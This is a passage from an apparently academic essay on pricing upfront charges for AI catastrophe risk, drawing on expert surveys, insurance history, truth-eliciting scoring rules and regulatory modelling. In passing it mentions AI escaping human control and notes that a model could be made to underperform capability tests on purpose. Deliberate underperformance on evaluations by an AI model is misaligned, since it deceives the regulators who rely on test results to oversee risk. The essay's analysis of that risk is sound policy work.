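A record without catastrophes puts an upper limit on the probability of one, but the limit is too high to be useful. If developers had completed 1,000 equally risky training runs without a catastrophe, a statistician could be 95 percent confident that the chance per run was below about three in 1,000. For a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion in harm, any charge up to about $30 billion per run would be consistent with that record. The real record is even less informative, because the runs were not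 equally risky. Safe experience with models that could not design a virus is weak evidence about the danger from a model with that ability.

Past losses can also mislead. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Lucretius problem", people's tendency to infer future risks only from what has already happened. Insurers often model total losses over a period t as X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t), where N(t) is the number of disasters and each Z is the loss from one of them. To use the formula, an analyst needs to know how often disasters happen and how large they tend to be. Nobody can estimate either figure for a kind of disaster that nobody has imagined, and a method that counts only past events assigns such a disaster a probability of zero.

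Most surveys cover AI as a whole over several decades, but the charge depends on how much risk a single training run or release adds. Suppose the chance of a $10 trillion disaster in the next five years is 2 percent if a developer goes ahead with a run and 1.99 percent if it does not. The run adds a risk of one in 10,000, so the charge is $1 billion. An expert who misjudged either figure by a tenth of a percentage point would change the charge by $10 billion.

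### What AI researchers estimate

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was higher because a minority of researchers gave very high answers.

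The same paper reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent to a similar question before the event. These people had chosen to attend, and the wording was slightly different, so their answers are poor evidence that expert opinion has changed since 2023. But an agency that recruited its experts from the people most interested in AI risk could get a similar result.

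Well-known people disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01 percent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The estimates differ partly because some are for the chance of extinction and others are for the chance that humanity permanently loses control of its future.

Another part may come from what the experts have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many who were highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. The sceptics might worry more if they knew the arguments, or people who were already worried could have been more likely to study them. An agency would have to choose between asking those who know the arguments best and asking a broader group that may be less committed to them.

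The format of the question can affect estimates more than the choice of experts. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered with a percentage. When they answered in the form "1 in X", the median was roughly one in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. Most people have little practice with very small probabilities, and a percentage scale may discourage them from giving one. A survey for setting charges would have to ask about such probabilities, because the risk from one training run should be far below 1 percent.

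Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could hold that view whether they put the probability of catastrophe at 1 percent or 50 percent, and the survey included no question that would give an agency a number it could use.

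### Forecasters and experts

People who know the most about a danger may not be good at estimating its odds. Several studies have compared such experts with "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament brought the two groups together from June to October 2022. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that some catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 6 percent chance of extinction by then, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 12 percent among experts and about 2 percent among superforecasters.

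A later project had 22 people who disagreed about AI work on the questions that divided them. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group, all experts, gave a 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. Neither group moved much towards the other's view. When the organisers asked about the death of more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the medians were 32 percent and 1 percent, which narrowed the gap from about 170-fold to 32-fold.

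The most recent estimates come from a panel of experts that answers new questions every few months. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The table gives the median expert's answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

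| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A tenth of humanity is 800 million people, so the loss would be at least $8,000 trillion at $10 million per death. If 1,000 training runs before 2030 contributed equally to the risk, the charge per run would be $6.4 billion in the slow scenario and $80 billion in the rapid one. The agency would have to set the charge before knowing which scenario would occur, and would have to guess how many runs there would be and how unequally they would contribute to the risk.

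The panel agreed much more closely about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. If such an event happens, both groups think it is as likely as not to come by 2035. The event would at last give an agency some loss data, though the agency could learn little from one accident with 50 deaths about the odds of one with millions.

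Agreement on the larger risks is unlikely to come soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that when panel members rated AI's effect on society by 2040 a second time, about a year after the first, 74 percent stayed within one point of their original rating.

Forecasts would be more useful for pricing if they depended on what a particular model could do. A small pilot in METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) came closer to this by having 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predict what would follow from hypothetical results on AI tests. For example, they estimated the chance that AI progress would more than triple in speed if AI had matched top human researchers on AI research tasks by 2027. An agency could use such estimates to work out in advance how a test result would change a developer's charge.

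### From test scores to expected losses

A quantitative risk model divides a disaster into steps and estimates the probability of each. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models of cyberattacks. Each calculates the expected loss per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₂) and so on, where each factor after the first is the chance of completing a step once the attacker has completed the one before.

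The models then estimate how AI changes each of these figures, using scores on two tests of hacking ability. Suppose that criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, each with five steps that succeed half the time, and that a successful attack does $2 million in damage. About 31 attacks succeed, for a loss of $62.5 million. If an AI model raises the success rate of each step to 60 percent, about 78 attacks succeed, and the loss rises to about $156 million. The added harm is $93 million, the kind of figure needed to set a charge. But small errors in the success rate compound over the five steps. If the true rate with AI is 55 percent per step, the added harm is only $38 million.

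Most of the inputs still come from people's judgement. For a model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. They then discussed their reasoning in an online workshop and answered again. Even after the discussion, their answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than for probabilities. Disagreement about the quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, and a catastrophe charge would need those high-capability estimates to be the most precise.

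Some answers also suggest that the task was confusing. One expert's estimate with AI assistance was a third of the starting value without it. Another gave the same estimates no matter how difficult a task the AI could complete. When a language model played five experts, its estimates of added risk were sometimes less than a tenth of the human ones. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet.

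Such a model is easier to build for ransomware than for the disasters a charge is meant to cover. Ransomware gangs have attacked thousands of businesses, so analysts know roughly how often they succeed without AI. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that some AI risks, such as losing control of a system, have no precedent, so early models must depend heavily on experts. The paper notes that US nuclear regulators also use expert estimates. But there are measured failure rates for reactor pumps, and none for the steps by which an AI system might escape human control.

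The models may still be useful for comparing safeguards. Experts who disagree about the number of attackers might agree that blocking a certain kind of request would halve the success rate of one step. Halving that rate would halve the expected loss whatever the other figures were, and an agency could use the estimate to set a discount on the developer's charge.

### How insurers have priced catastrophes

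Insurers have priced cover for rare disasters with little data before. In a 2025 article, Trout reviews their record in four markets and concludes that they do fairly well with dangers they recognise but cannot measure precisely, and badly with dangers they have not thought of.

Trout counts cyber insurance as a success. Insurers usually aim to pay out 40 to 60 percent of premiums in claims, a share called the loss ratio. In 2017, the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet the loss ratio for US cyber insurance was only 32.4 percent. Ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes mainly to criminals exploiting the pandemic, and later returned to normal. The profits show that insurers priced the losses they accepted, but most cyber policies have low limits or exclude catastrophes, and an AI charge would cover catastrophic losses.

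The Covid-19 pandemic hurt some insurers much more than others. Life insurers had long included epidemics in their models and came through fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not considered how the same disease could cause them losses. They had not expected long lockdowns, and some of them lost in court after assuming that their policies excluded pandemics.

Nuclear power is the most encouraging case. A 1981 study inferred from insurance premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of running one reactor. A 1975 government study had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found that the insurers' figure was closer. Premiums also have to cover costs, profit and a margin for uncertainty, so the insurers may have believed the risk was lower than their prices implied. A charge based on the government's figure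 would have been about one-fiftieth of a charge based on the insurers' figure.

Insurers failed most clearly at pricing terrorism. Before September 2001, US insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then dropped the cover or raised prices steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. The risk had not suddenly grown that much, so the old price was far too low, the new one was far too high, or both.

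AI catastrophes have something in common with each of these cases. Experts have identified many possible disasters, so insurers could treat those as recognised dangers. But new AI abilities may create dangers that nobody has listed. Insurers usually start covering a new risk by selling small policies, then use the claims to check whether they set the right price. Trout says this is not feasible when the first claim could be ruinous.

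Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that they might now charge 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit for up to a few hundred million dollars of cover against AI catastrophes, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for typical cyber insurance. Much of that price probably compensates insurers for not knowing the odds, since a price of 10 percent based only on expected losses would mean that they expected to pay the full limit once every ten years. An agency therefore could not simply apply the same percentage to a $10 trillion disaster.

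### Costing disasters that have not happened

In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (2026), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his co-authors, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, propose that the government ask insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical AI catastrophes, as it already does for terrorist attacks. In April 2026 the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met leading banks to discuss the dangers of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, and Carpenter and his co-authors describe the meeting as an admission that nobody was ready.

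The terrorism exercise is part of the insurance programme that Congress created after September 2001. Each year the Treasury publishes a detailed scenario, and insurers estimate their losses and how much they and the government would each pay. In the 2026 version, terrorists hijack a cargo plane and crash it into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. The scenario specifies the coordinates of the crash and how long the cloud service takes to recover. Almost all insurers with substantial business in the relevant lines have had to take part since 2017. One modelled attack on nuclear plants produced a total loss of more than $240 billion.

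The terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run. An AI version would be worth trying at many times that price, because its estimates could affect charges of billions of dollars. Writing the scenarios would also help officials notice weaknesses they could fix at once, even if the cost estimates were poor. Carpenter and his co-authors acknowledge that an AI disaster could be global and set off others, which would make its cost much harder to estimate than that of a plane crash in Virginia.

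The exercise asks insurers how large a loss would be, but to set an upfront charge, the agency would also need to know how likely the loss is. If insurers estimated the loss at $2 trillion instead of $10 trillion, the charge would fall by 80 percent for any given probability. Insurers also report what they would owe on policies they have sold, while the charge is for harm that insurance doesn't cover. An AI version would therefore also have to ask about uninsured deaths and damage, which insurers have less experience estimating.

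*Dark Speculation* proposes that one team write scenarios, underwriters give each a probability and a loss, and officials combine the results. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. They expect this to temper exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because underwriters would give little weight to an implausible story, however vivid. They also favour detailed scenarios, which make it easier to see how someone could have prevented the disaster.

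Underwriters know what buildings and lost business cost, but the weak point is that they have no special insight into whether a model could help someone make a virus. Like a state assessor of virus research, they would also lose nothing by giving a wrong answer, unless the agency found a way to reward accuracy. The list of scenarios would never be complete, so if the imagined disasters added up to a one in 10,000 risk, the true risk could be higher by an unknown amount.

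### How much the charge depends on the probability

Experts' probability estimates differ so much that they would lead to very different charges. The table assumes a $10 trillion disaster and a project worth $8 billion to its developer.

| Probability of the disaster | Charge | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | Pays about 1 percent of the project's value and goes ahead |
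| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | Drops the project |
| 1 in 10 | $1 trillion | Drops the project, as any developer would |

If three equally respected experts gave these three estimates, the agency would have to decide how to combine them. The median is one in 1,000, for a charge of $10 billion. The mean is about one in 30, for a charge of $337 billion. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct choice, because expected harm is proportional to the probability. But a single high estimate can dominate the mean. If 99 experts said one in 100,000 and one said one in 10, the median charge would be $100 million and the mean charge about $10.1 billion. Almost all of the mean charge would come from one person's estimate, so that person's honesty and knowledge would matter a great deal.

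The probability also determines which precautions are worth buying. In the earlier example, a developer could halve the risk of a $10 trillion disaster for $2 billion. Under a risk-rated charge, it would do so only if the agency put the original risk above one in 2,500. If the true risk was one in 1,000 but the agency charged for one in 100,000, the precaution would reduce the charge by only $50 million, so the developer would not spend the $2 billion. An agency can reward a precaution too little even if it correctly estimates that the precaution halves the risk.

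### Is a rough price better than none?

Developers now pay nothing in advance for uninsurable harm, which would be the right price only if the risk were zero. Trout similarly argues that even crude insurance premiums would make developers face costs that competition encourages them to play down. He adds that underwriters of terrorism insurance tend to regard their models as very uncertain but better than nothing.

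How inaccurate the charge can be depends on whether it is too high or too low. Let h be the true expected harm from each project and c the charge. Under the same assumption as in the earlier comparison of taxes and liability, the loss from a wrong charge is proportional to the square of the error, (c − h)². With no charge, the loss is proportional to h². A charge that is too low is therefore still better than none, as is one that is too high but less than 2h, while a charge above 2h is worse than none.

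A charge is better than nothing only if it is closer to the correct amount than zero is, which is a hard condition to meet when probability estimates differ by a factor of 10,000. For a $10 trillion disaster, a $10 billion charge meets it only if the true probability is above one in 2,000. If the probability is one in 100,000, the correct charge is $100 million. An agency that charged $10 billion would then be wrong by $9.9 billion, compared with $100 million if it had charged nothing.

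Overcharging a single large project can deprive society of no more than the project's benefits. Suppose those benefits, including the gains to customers, are $20 billion, and the risk is either one in 10 or one in 100,000. The expected harm from going ahead is then either $1 trillion or $0.1 billion. Stopping the project is the better choice if there is more than about a 2 percent chance that the higher estimate is right. This favours charging too much over charging too little. It also means that an estimate that officials think is probably wrong could decide the outcome, which is a milder form of the problem Weitzman raised.

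A charge too low to change any decision would only raise money, and a company could point to its payment as proof that officials consider the danger slight. Such a charge would be worse than none if it led a legislature to drop a safety rule that worked.

Rough prices can also fail by making the safer developer pay more than the more dangerous one. Suppose two companies are competing for a market worth $5 billion to the winner, and the expected harm is $1 billion from one company's system and $10 billion from the other's. With no charge, either company could win. If the agency confused the two and charged the safer company $10 billion and the more dangerous one $1 billion, only the more dangerous system would go ahead. If it instead charged $2 billion for the safer system and $6 billion for the other, both charges would still be far from the expected harm, but only the safer system would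 go ahead.

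## Can experts and developers be paid to report the risk honestly?

A developer usually knows more than outsiders about how dangerous its model is, because it has test results that nobody else has seen. It also has the most to gain from a low estimate. If it persuaded an agency that the chance of a $10 trillion disaster was one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, its charge would fall by $900 million.

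The usual way to get honest forecasts is to wait for the outcome and pay for accuracy. Under the Brier score, a forecaster loses the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes there is a 30 percent chance of rain loses least, on average, by saying 30 percent. But nobody could collect a payment after extinction, and even for rare disasters that people would survive, the rule gives little incentive to be honest. An expert who believed the risk was one in 1,000 and reported zero would expect to lose only a millionth of a point by lying. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) adds that feedback on such forecasts comes slowly and that good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

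### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Trout's insurance program would instead use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule for surveys whose answers nobody can check. Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published it in 2004. Each respondent picks an answer and predicts what share of respondents will pick each one. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. A respondent who picks answer k scores

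ln(xₖ / yₖ) + α Σⱼ xⱼ ln(qⱼ / xⱼ)

The first part scores the respondent's answer, k. xₖ is the share of respondents who picked that answer, and yₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share (the nth root of the product of all n predictions). The second part scores the respondent's predictions, where qⱼ is the predicted share for answer j and Σⱼ adds up the results for all the answers. The positive number α sets how much the predictions count.

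Suppose 30 percent of experts say the risk from a training run exceeds one in 1,000, but everyone predicted that only 15 percent would. Experts who gave that answer score ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69, and the rest score ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19. If α is 1, each expert also loses 0.07 for the inaccurate prediction. The scores then add up to zero, so respondents with low scores in effect pay those with high ones.

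The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose all the experts start out believing that either 20 percent or 60 percent of them privately consider the risk high, and that the two figures are equally likely. An expert who considers the risk high will then think 60 percent is three times as likely as 20 percent, and predict that half the group will answer "high". An expert who considers it low will predict that a third will. The table shows the score each expert can expect for each answer if everyone else is honest.

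| The expert's private view | Expected score for answering "high" | Expected score for answering "low" |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| The risk is low | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both do best by telling the truth, so honesty is an equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by being the only one to change. The proof assumes that respondents share a starting belief, update it correctly, want only to maximise their scores, and are so numerous that no single answer affects the averages. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, doubt that real surveys meet all these conditions. They also point out other equilibria. For example, if everyone swapped "high" and "low", the scores would reward the swapped answers just as much.

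Few people understand the most advanced models, so the group might be small. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that Witkowski and Parkes found a case in which the method fails with three respondents. It also notes that a prediction of exactly zero can bring an unlimited penalty. Witkowski and Parkes designed a variant for small groups and yes-or-no questions. In it, a respondent's answer shifts a second person's prediction up or down by a fixed amount, and the respondent is paid partly for how well the shifted prediction matches a third person's answer.

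Yes-or-no questions are also a problem because experts' opinions are more finely graded than the answers. According to *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025), respondents under the small-group variant settle on a cut-off that depends on what they expect others to believe. If an agency asked whether the risk exceeded one in 1,000, an expert who put it at one in 500 might still earn more by saying no. The agency could get more detail by offering several ranges, but a range from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 would leave the charge for a $10 trillion disaster anywhere between $1 billion and $10 billion.

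### Trout's safeguards

The proof requires respondents to care only about their scores, but developers would also care about their fees. Suppose an agency bases the fee on the average of 100 estimates of the risk of a $10 trillion disaster. A developer that believes the risk is one in 1,000 but reports zero lowers the average by one in 100,000 and its own fee by $100 million. If lying lowers its score by about 0.30 points, as it does for the first expert in the table, the agency would have to pay roughly $330 million per point to make honesty worthwhile.

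Trout would therefore have mostly independent experts answer the survey. This limits the developers' influence, but independent experts can have interests too. Some may own shares in AI companies or hope to work for them, and others may belong to safety groups that raise more money when the public is worried. They also haven't seen the developers' unpublished tests and may have to rely on the results the developers choose to release.

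He would also ignore a developer's answer when setting that developer's fee. The developer then gains nothing directly by understating the risk, but its answer still affects its rivals' fees, so it has a reason to exaggerate. Reporting a risk of one in 100 instead of one in 1,000 would add $900 million to each rival's fee for a similar run. The agency could leave developers' answers out of every fee, but then it would lose the information it wanted from them.

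Rivals might prefer to help one another by underreporting risk. If four developers each put a fifth developer's risk at zero instead of one in 1,000, the fifth would save about $400 million, and it could underreport their risks in return. Trout proposes fines for such collusion. If investigators caught one case in ten, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion to make collusion unprofitable on average. Developers might not need an agreement, since each could see that low estimates benefited them all. A court would struggle to tell this from a sincere shared opinion.

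His last rule would bar companies from polling the experts privately before the survey. An expert who already knew that 60 percent of the group would say "high" could score 0.34 by agreeing and −0.34 by disagreeing, whatever she believed. But companies could learn much the same from public surveys, conferences, conversations and the previous year's survey results. An agency could keep those results secret, but then developers would have to pay fees without seeing the evidence for the fees.

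Trout wanted to include developers partly to bring out their secrets, but these rules also give them little reason to reveal any. Suppose a developer considered the risk low until its engineers found that their new model could help someone make a virus. The other experts don't know about the discovery, so it doesn't change how they will answer. The developer's expected scores are still those in the bottom row of the table, and "low" still pays better than "high". The method rewards people for opinions they expect others to share, and a secret gives them little reason to expect that. If the survey included several engineers who knew about the discovery, each would have more reason to report it, but they would still be a small part of the group.

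### What the experiments found

Weaver and Prelec tested the truth serum by asking people which names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were made up, so any claim to recognise one was a lie or a mistake. In the first experiment, 133 people took part, and some earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to know. A $25 prize went to each person in the highest-scoring third of the truth serum groups and to a random third of people in the other groups. The second experiment, with 117 students, paid 25 cents per claimed item and showed people in the truth serum groups what each answer had earned.

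| Incentives | Fakes claimed, first experiment | Fakes claimed, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No special incentive | 20% | 24% |
| Payment for each item claimed | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Truth serum and payment for each item claimed | 14% | 16% |

The truth serum removed nearly all the effect of being paid to exaggerate. But Weaver and Prelec had deliberately set the payments so that honesty was worth more. In the first experiment, a person with typical knowledge could gain $4.17 by claiming to know everything, while a one-in-three chance of $25 was worth $8.33. An agency would find it much harder to offer a developer more than the developer could save through a lower fee.

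The first experiment also illustrates the danger of collusion, which is that the formula can reward people for lying when enough of them lie in the same direction. In the group paid only to exaggerate, so many people claimed to know the fakes that a false claim would have scored 0.23 on average, compared with 0.08 for an honest denial.

Later experiments by the same pair had encouraging results. When 27 people were shown their payments without an explanation, they claimed fewer fakes as the survey went on. In another test, people who had signed an oath to tell the truth claimed 52 percent of the fakes, compared with 21 percent under the truth serum. In the last experiment, people voted on donating $4 to the arts. The share in favour was 44 percent when real money was at stake, 76 percent when the vote was imaginary, and 47 percent when the imaginary vote used the truth serum.

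The effect was smaller in a much larger test. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, paid 3,854 people a cent for every coin flip they reported as heads. Honest reports would have averaged 50 percent tails, but tails made up 43 percent of reports in the ordinary group and 47 percent in the truth serum group. In a similar test with dice, people who could see the current score for each answer were not significantly more honest than those who were only told that an algorithm was checking their honesty. One person's coin flip is no evidence about anyone else's, so the theory gives little reason for honest reports to score better. The warning may have mattered more than the scores, and it would probably work less well on a company that had studied the formula.

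Two more recent studies, whose researchers committed to their methods in advance, found no benefit. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022), Schoenegger and Verheyen tried to repeat an earlier finding that the method changed people's answers to philosophical questions. They planned for 700 participants in four groups, which let them separate the effect of the truth serum from the effects of higher pay and of predicting other people's answers. They found no significant difference between the truth serum and ordinary pay, and weak evidence that making predictions changed answers by itself.

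Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, asked 877 people whether they agreed with ten statements that are awkward to endorse, such as that some groups of people are inferior to others. They expected the truth serum to make people admit to more of these views. Instead, average agreement was about 23 on a scale from 10 to 50 in the two truth serum groups and 25 in the group on ordinary pay. People in the truth serum groups may have been hiding their opinions, or they may have thought harder and sincerely disagreed. The largest bonus was also only £1. Neville and Williams conclude that their results "cast serious doubt" on using the method in such surveys.

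Explaining the payments fully could make reports less honest. *Belief Elicitation* tested a different payment rule, which paid the most for honest reports of a known probability. When participants saw exactly how the rule worked, more than 40 percent of their reports were false, and only 15 percent of participants were consistently truthful. They were most honest when the researchers withheld the payment amounts. An agency charging companies billions of dollars could hardly keep its formula secret.

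### Honest but wrong

Even a perfect truth serum would reveal only what people believe. Weaver and Prelec found that 43 percent of people in one truth serum group claimed to know *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy*, a film that does not exist. The first two *Sister Act* films do exist, so many of these people probably made an honest mistake. AI experts who have read the same papers could share a similar mistake. If they all underestimated the risk, a charge based on their honest answers would be too low.

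*Collective Revelation* proposes a method for combining expert opinions that rewards honesty, gives more weight to better-informed experts, and does not need to wait for the outcome. Earlier methods, including the truth serum, had only some of these features. However, no method can add information that none of the experts has.

Reciprocal scoring is simpler. Two separate teams of good forecasters each try to predict the other team's median estimate. If all of them expect the others to look for the truth, their best strategy is to look for it too. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested a version of this with 1,284 people, who predicted things such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases a few weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, another for matching the actual outcomes, and a third only by chance. On the main measure, the first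 two groups were about equally accurate and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring by outcomes.

The method can also estimate how much an action changes a risk, which an agency needs to know. Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen strong forecasters how many Americans would die of Covid-19 with and without various policies. An agency could ask how likely a disaster is with and without a particular training run, although nobody would observe both outcomes.

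But reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to ignore anything the other team doesn't know. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, since if each of 50 people has a 10 percent chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 percent. That works for an obscure article but not for a test result that a company keeps secret. Forecasters would also score best by repeating a popular error if they expect the other team to share it. The experiment could not show how serious these problems would be for AI catastrophes, because forecasters could look for the answers to its questions in public data.

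### Markets and track records

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens. A price of 5 cents then suggests a probability of about 5 percent. A contract on human extinction would be worthless because no one could collect, and even for a disaster that people would survive, a long wait for payment can distort the price. At 5 percent interest, a guaranteed payment of $1 in 2100 would be worth less than 3 cents today.

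A developer might also push the price down by selling contracts cheaply. It would lose money only if the disaster happened, when it might be bankrupt anyway. The market could discourage this by making sellers deposit the full dollar for each contract, but a developer might still tie up the money if it hoped to save hundreds of millions of dollars in fees.

Markets that depend on a decision can also mislead because the decision may reflect how high the risk already is. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates, which governments are more likely to impose when many people are dying. Forecasters might therefore predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if they thought masks saved lives. Similarly, if a developer releases a model only after reassuring tests, traders may predict fewer disasters after a release than after a cancellation, even though the release adds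 risk.

Forecasts of smaller, earlier events avoid most of these problems. If an expert believes that the chance of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack next year is 30 percent but reports 10 percent, the expected loss under the Brier score is 0.04 points. That is 40,000 times the loss for reporting zero when the expert believes the chance is one in 1,000. The agency could then give more weight to the catastrophe estimates of people who had predicted such events well. It could choose questions like those in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which concerned and sceptical forecasters looked for events by 2030 that would most change their minds.

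Good short-term forecasters may still disagree about catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked the 2022 tournament's forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, which gives an agency little reason to prefer the experts' estimates of extinction risk to the superforecasters' much lower ones. The results are also weak evidence for ranking individuals. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the project that first identified superforecasters, estimates that separating skill from luck takes about 100 questions.

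An agency could also use short-term forecasts to draw on developers' private knowledge. Before a training run, each developer could predict how well the new model would do on a set of dangerous tasks, and put down a large deposit that it would lose if independent testers found the model much more capable than predicted. Unlike the truth serum, this would reward a developer for using information that nobody else had. But the developer could make the model do badly on the tests on purpose, and the agency would still have to estimate the odds of a catastrophe from the test scores.

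## Does a charge work when developers and regulators disagree about the danger?

A developer that reports its opinion honestly may still disagree with the regulator. Suppose releasing an AI system would earn its developer $10 billion. The regulator, acting for society, expects the release to do $12 billion of damage, while the developer expects $2 billion. They could agree that a disaster would cost $1.2 trillion and disagree only about its probability, which the regulator puts at one in 100 and the developer at one in 600.

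If the developer had to pay for the damage afterwards, it would expect to pay $2 billion and keep $8 billion, so it would release the system. It would do so even if it could afford the whole $1.2 trillion, so this problem is different from the limited assets in Shavell's examples. An upfront charge of $12 billion would stop the release, because the developer would owe the money whatever it believed about the risk. A court could get the same result by awarding six times the damage, but it would need to know the developer's private estimate of the risk, and no multiple would deter a developer that saw no risk.

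Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model this kind of disagreement mathematically in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They conclude that required testing followed by official approval works better than any ordinary tax.

### Testing before release

In the model, one developer sells an AI system to N households over two periods. In the first period, it can sell to everyone or run a beta test, selling to a limited group to learn about the dangers. In the second, it can release the system widely or withdraw it. Each additional user does a little harm to every household. The developer suffers either no harm or as much as one household.

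A larger test is more likely to reveal something useful. With m test users, the chance is (m/k)ᵃ, where k is the number of users needed to be certain of learning something useful and a is between 0 and 1. If k is one million and a is 0.5, a test on 10,000 people has a 10 percent chance of revealing something useful, and a test on 250,000 people has a 50 percent chance. But a test of a risky system also does harm, so the regulator wants to stop adding users when one more would do more harm than the extra chance to learn is worth.

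If the developer and the regulator agree about the danger, charging the developer for the damage that actually occurs leads to the best outcome. The developer is the only seller and charges users as much as they will pay, so it collects the full value of the system. It also expects to pay for all the harm to others. Its profit therefore rises and falls with society's gain, and it makes the right choices about testing and release.

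An optimistic developer expects to pay less than the regulator thinks it will, so it releases some systems that the regulator would hold back. Guerreiro and colleagues show that an upfront charge can solve this problem, but only with two corrections for the developer's beliefs.

The first correction accounts for harm to the developer itself, which an optimistic developer underestimates. Let r be the regulator's estimate of the harm that one user does to each household, and d the developer's estimate. The charge per user at the release stage is Nr + χ(r − d), where χ is 1 if the developer suffers like a household and 0 if it suffers nothing. With N = 100 million households, the correction is at most a hundred-millionth of the main charge. The correction is zero when χ is 0, which is why the $12 billion charge in the first example needed no adjustment.

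The second correction matters more. An optimistic developer expects a test to go well, so it values the test more highly than the regulator does. Suppose the expected harm from each test user exceeds the system's value to that user by $1,000. If the results are good enough, a wide release will bring society a net gain of $5 billion. The regulator thinks there is a 20 percent chance of such results, so it values the information from the test at $1 billion. The developer thinks the chance is 40 percent, so it values the information at $2 billion.

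With the learning curve above, the regulator would test on 250,000 people. The test would cost society $250 million and have a 50 percent chance of producing information worth $1 billion, for an expected net gain of $250 million. A developer that paid only for expected harm would test on a million people. By the regulator's estimates, that test would cost $1 billion and produce information worth $1 billion, for no net gain.

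An extra charge of $1,000 per test user would bring this developer back to 250,000 test users. But a developer that agreed with the regulator would test on only 62,500 people if it faced the same charge. The regulator therefore has to know what each developer believes, and every developer has a reason to claim that it shares the regulator's worries, because only optimistic developers would have to pay the extra charge.

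### The best tax and the best rule

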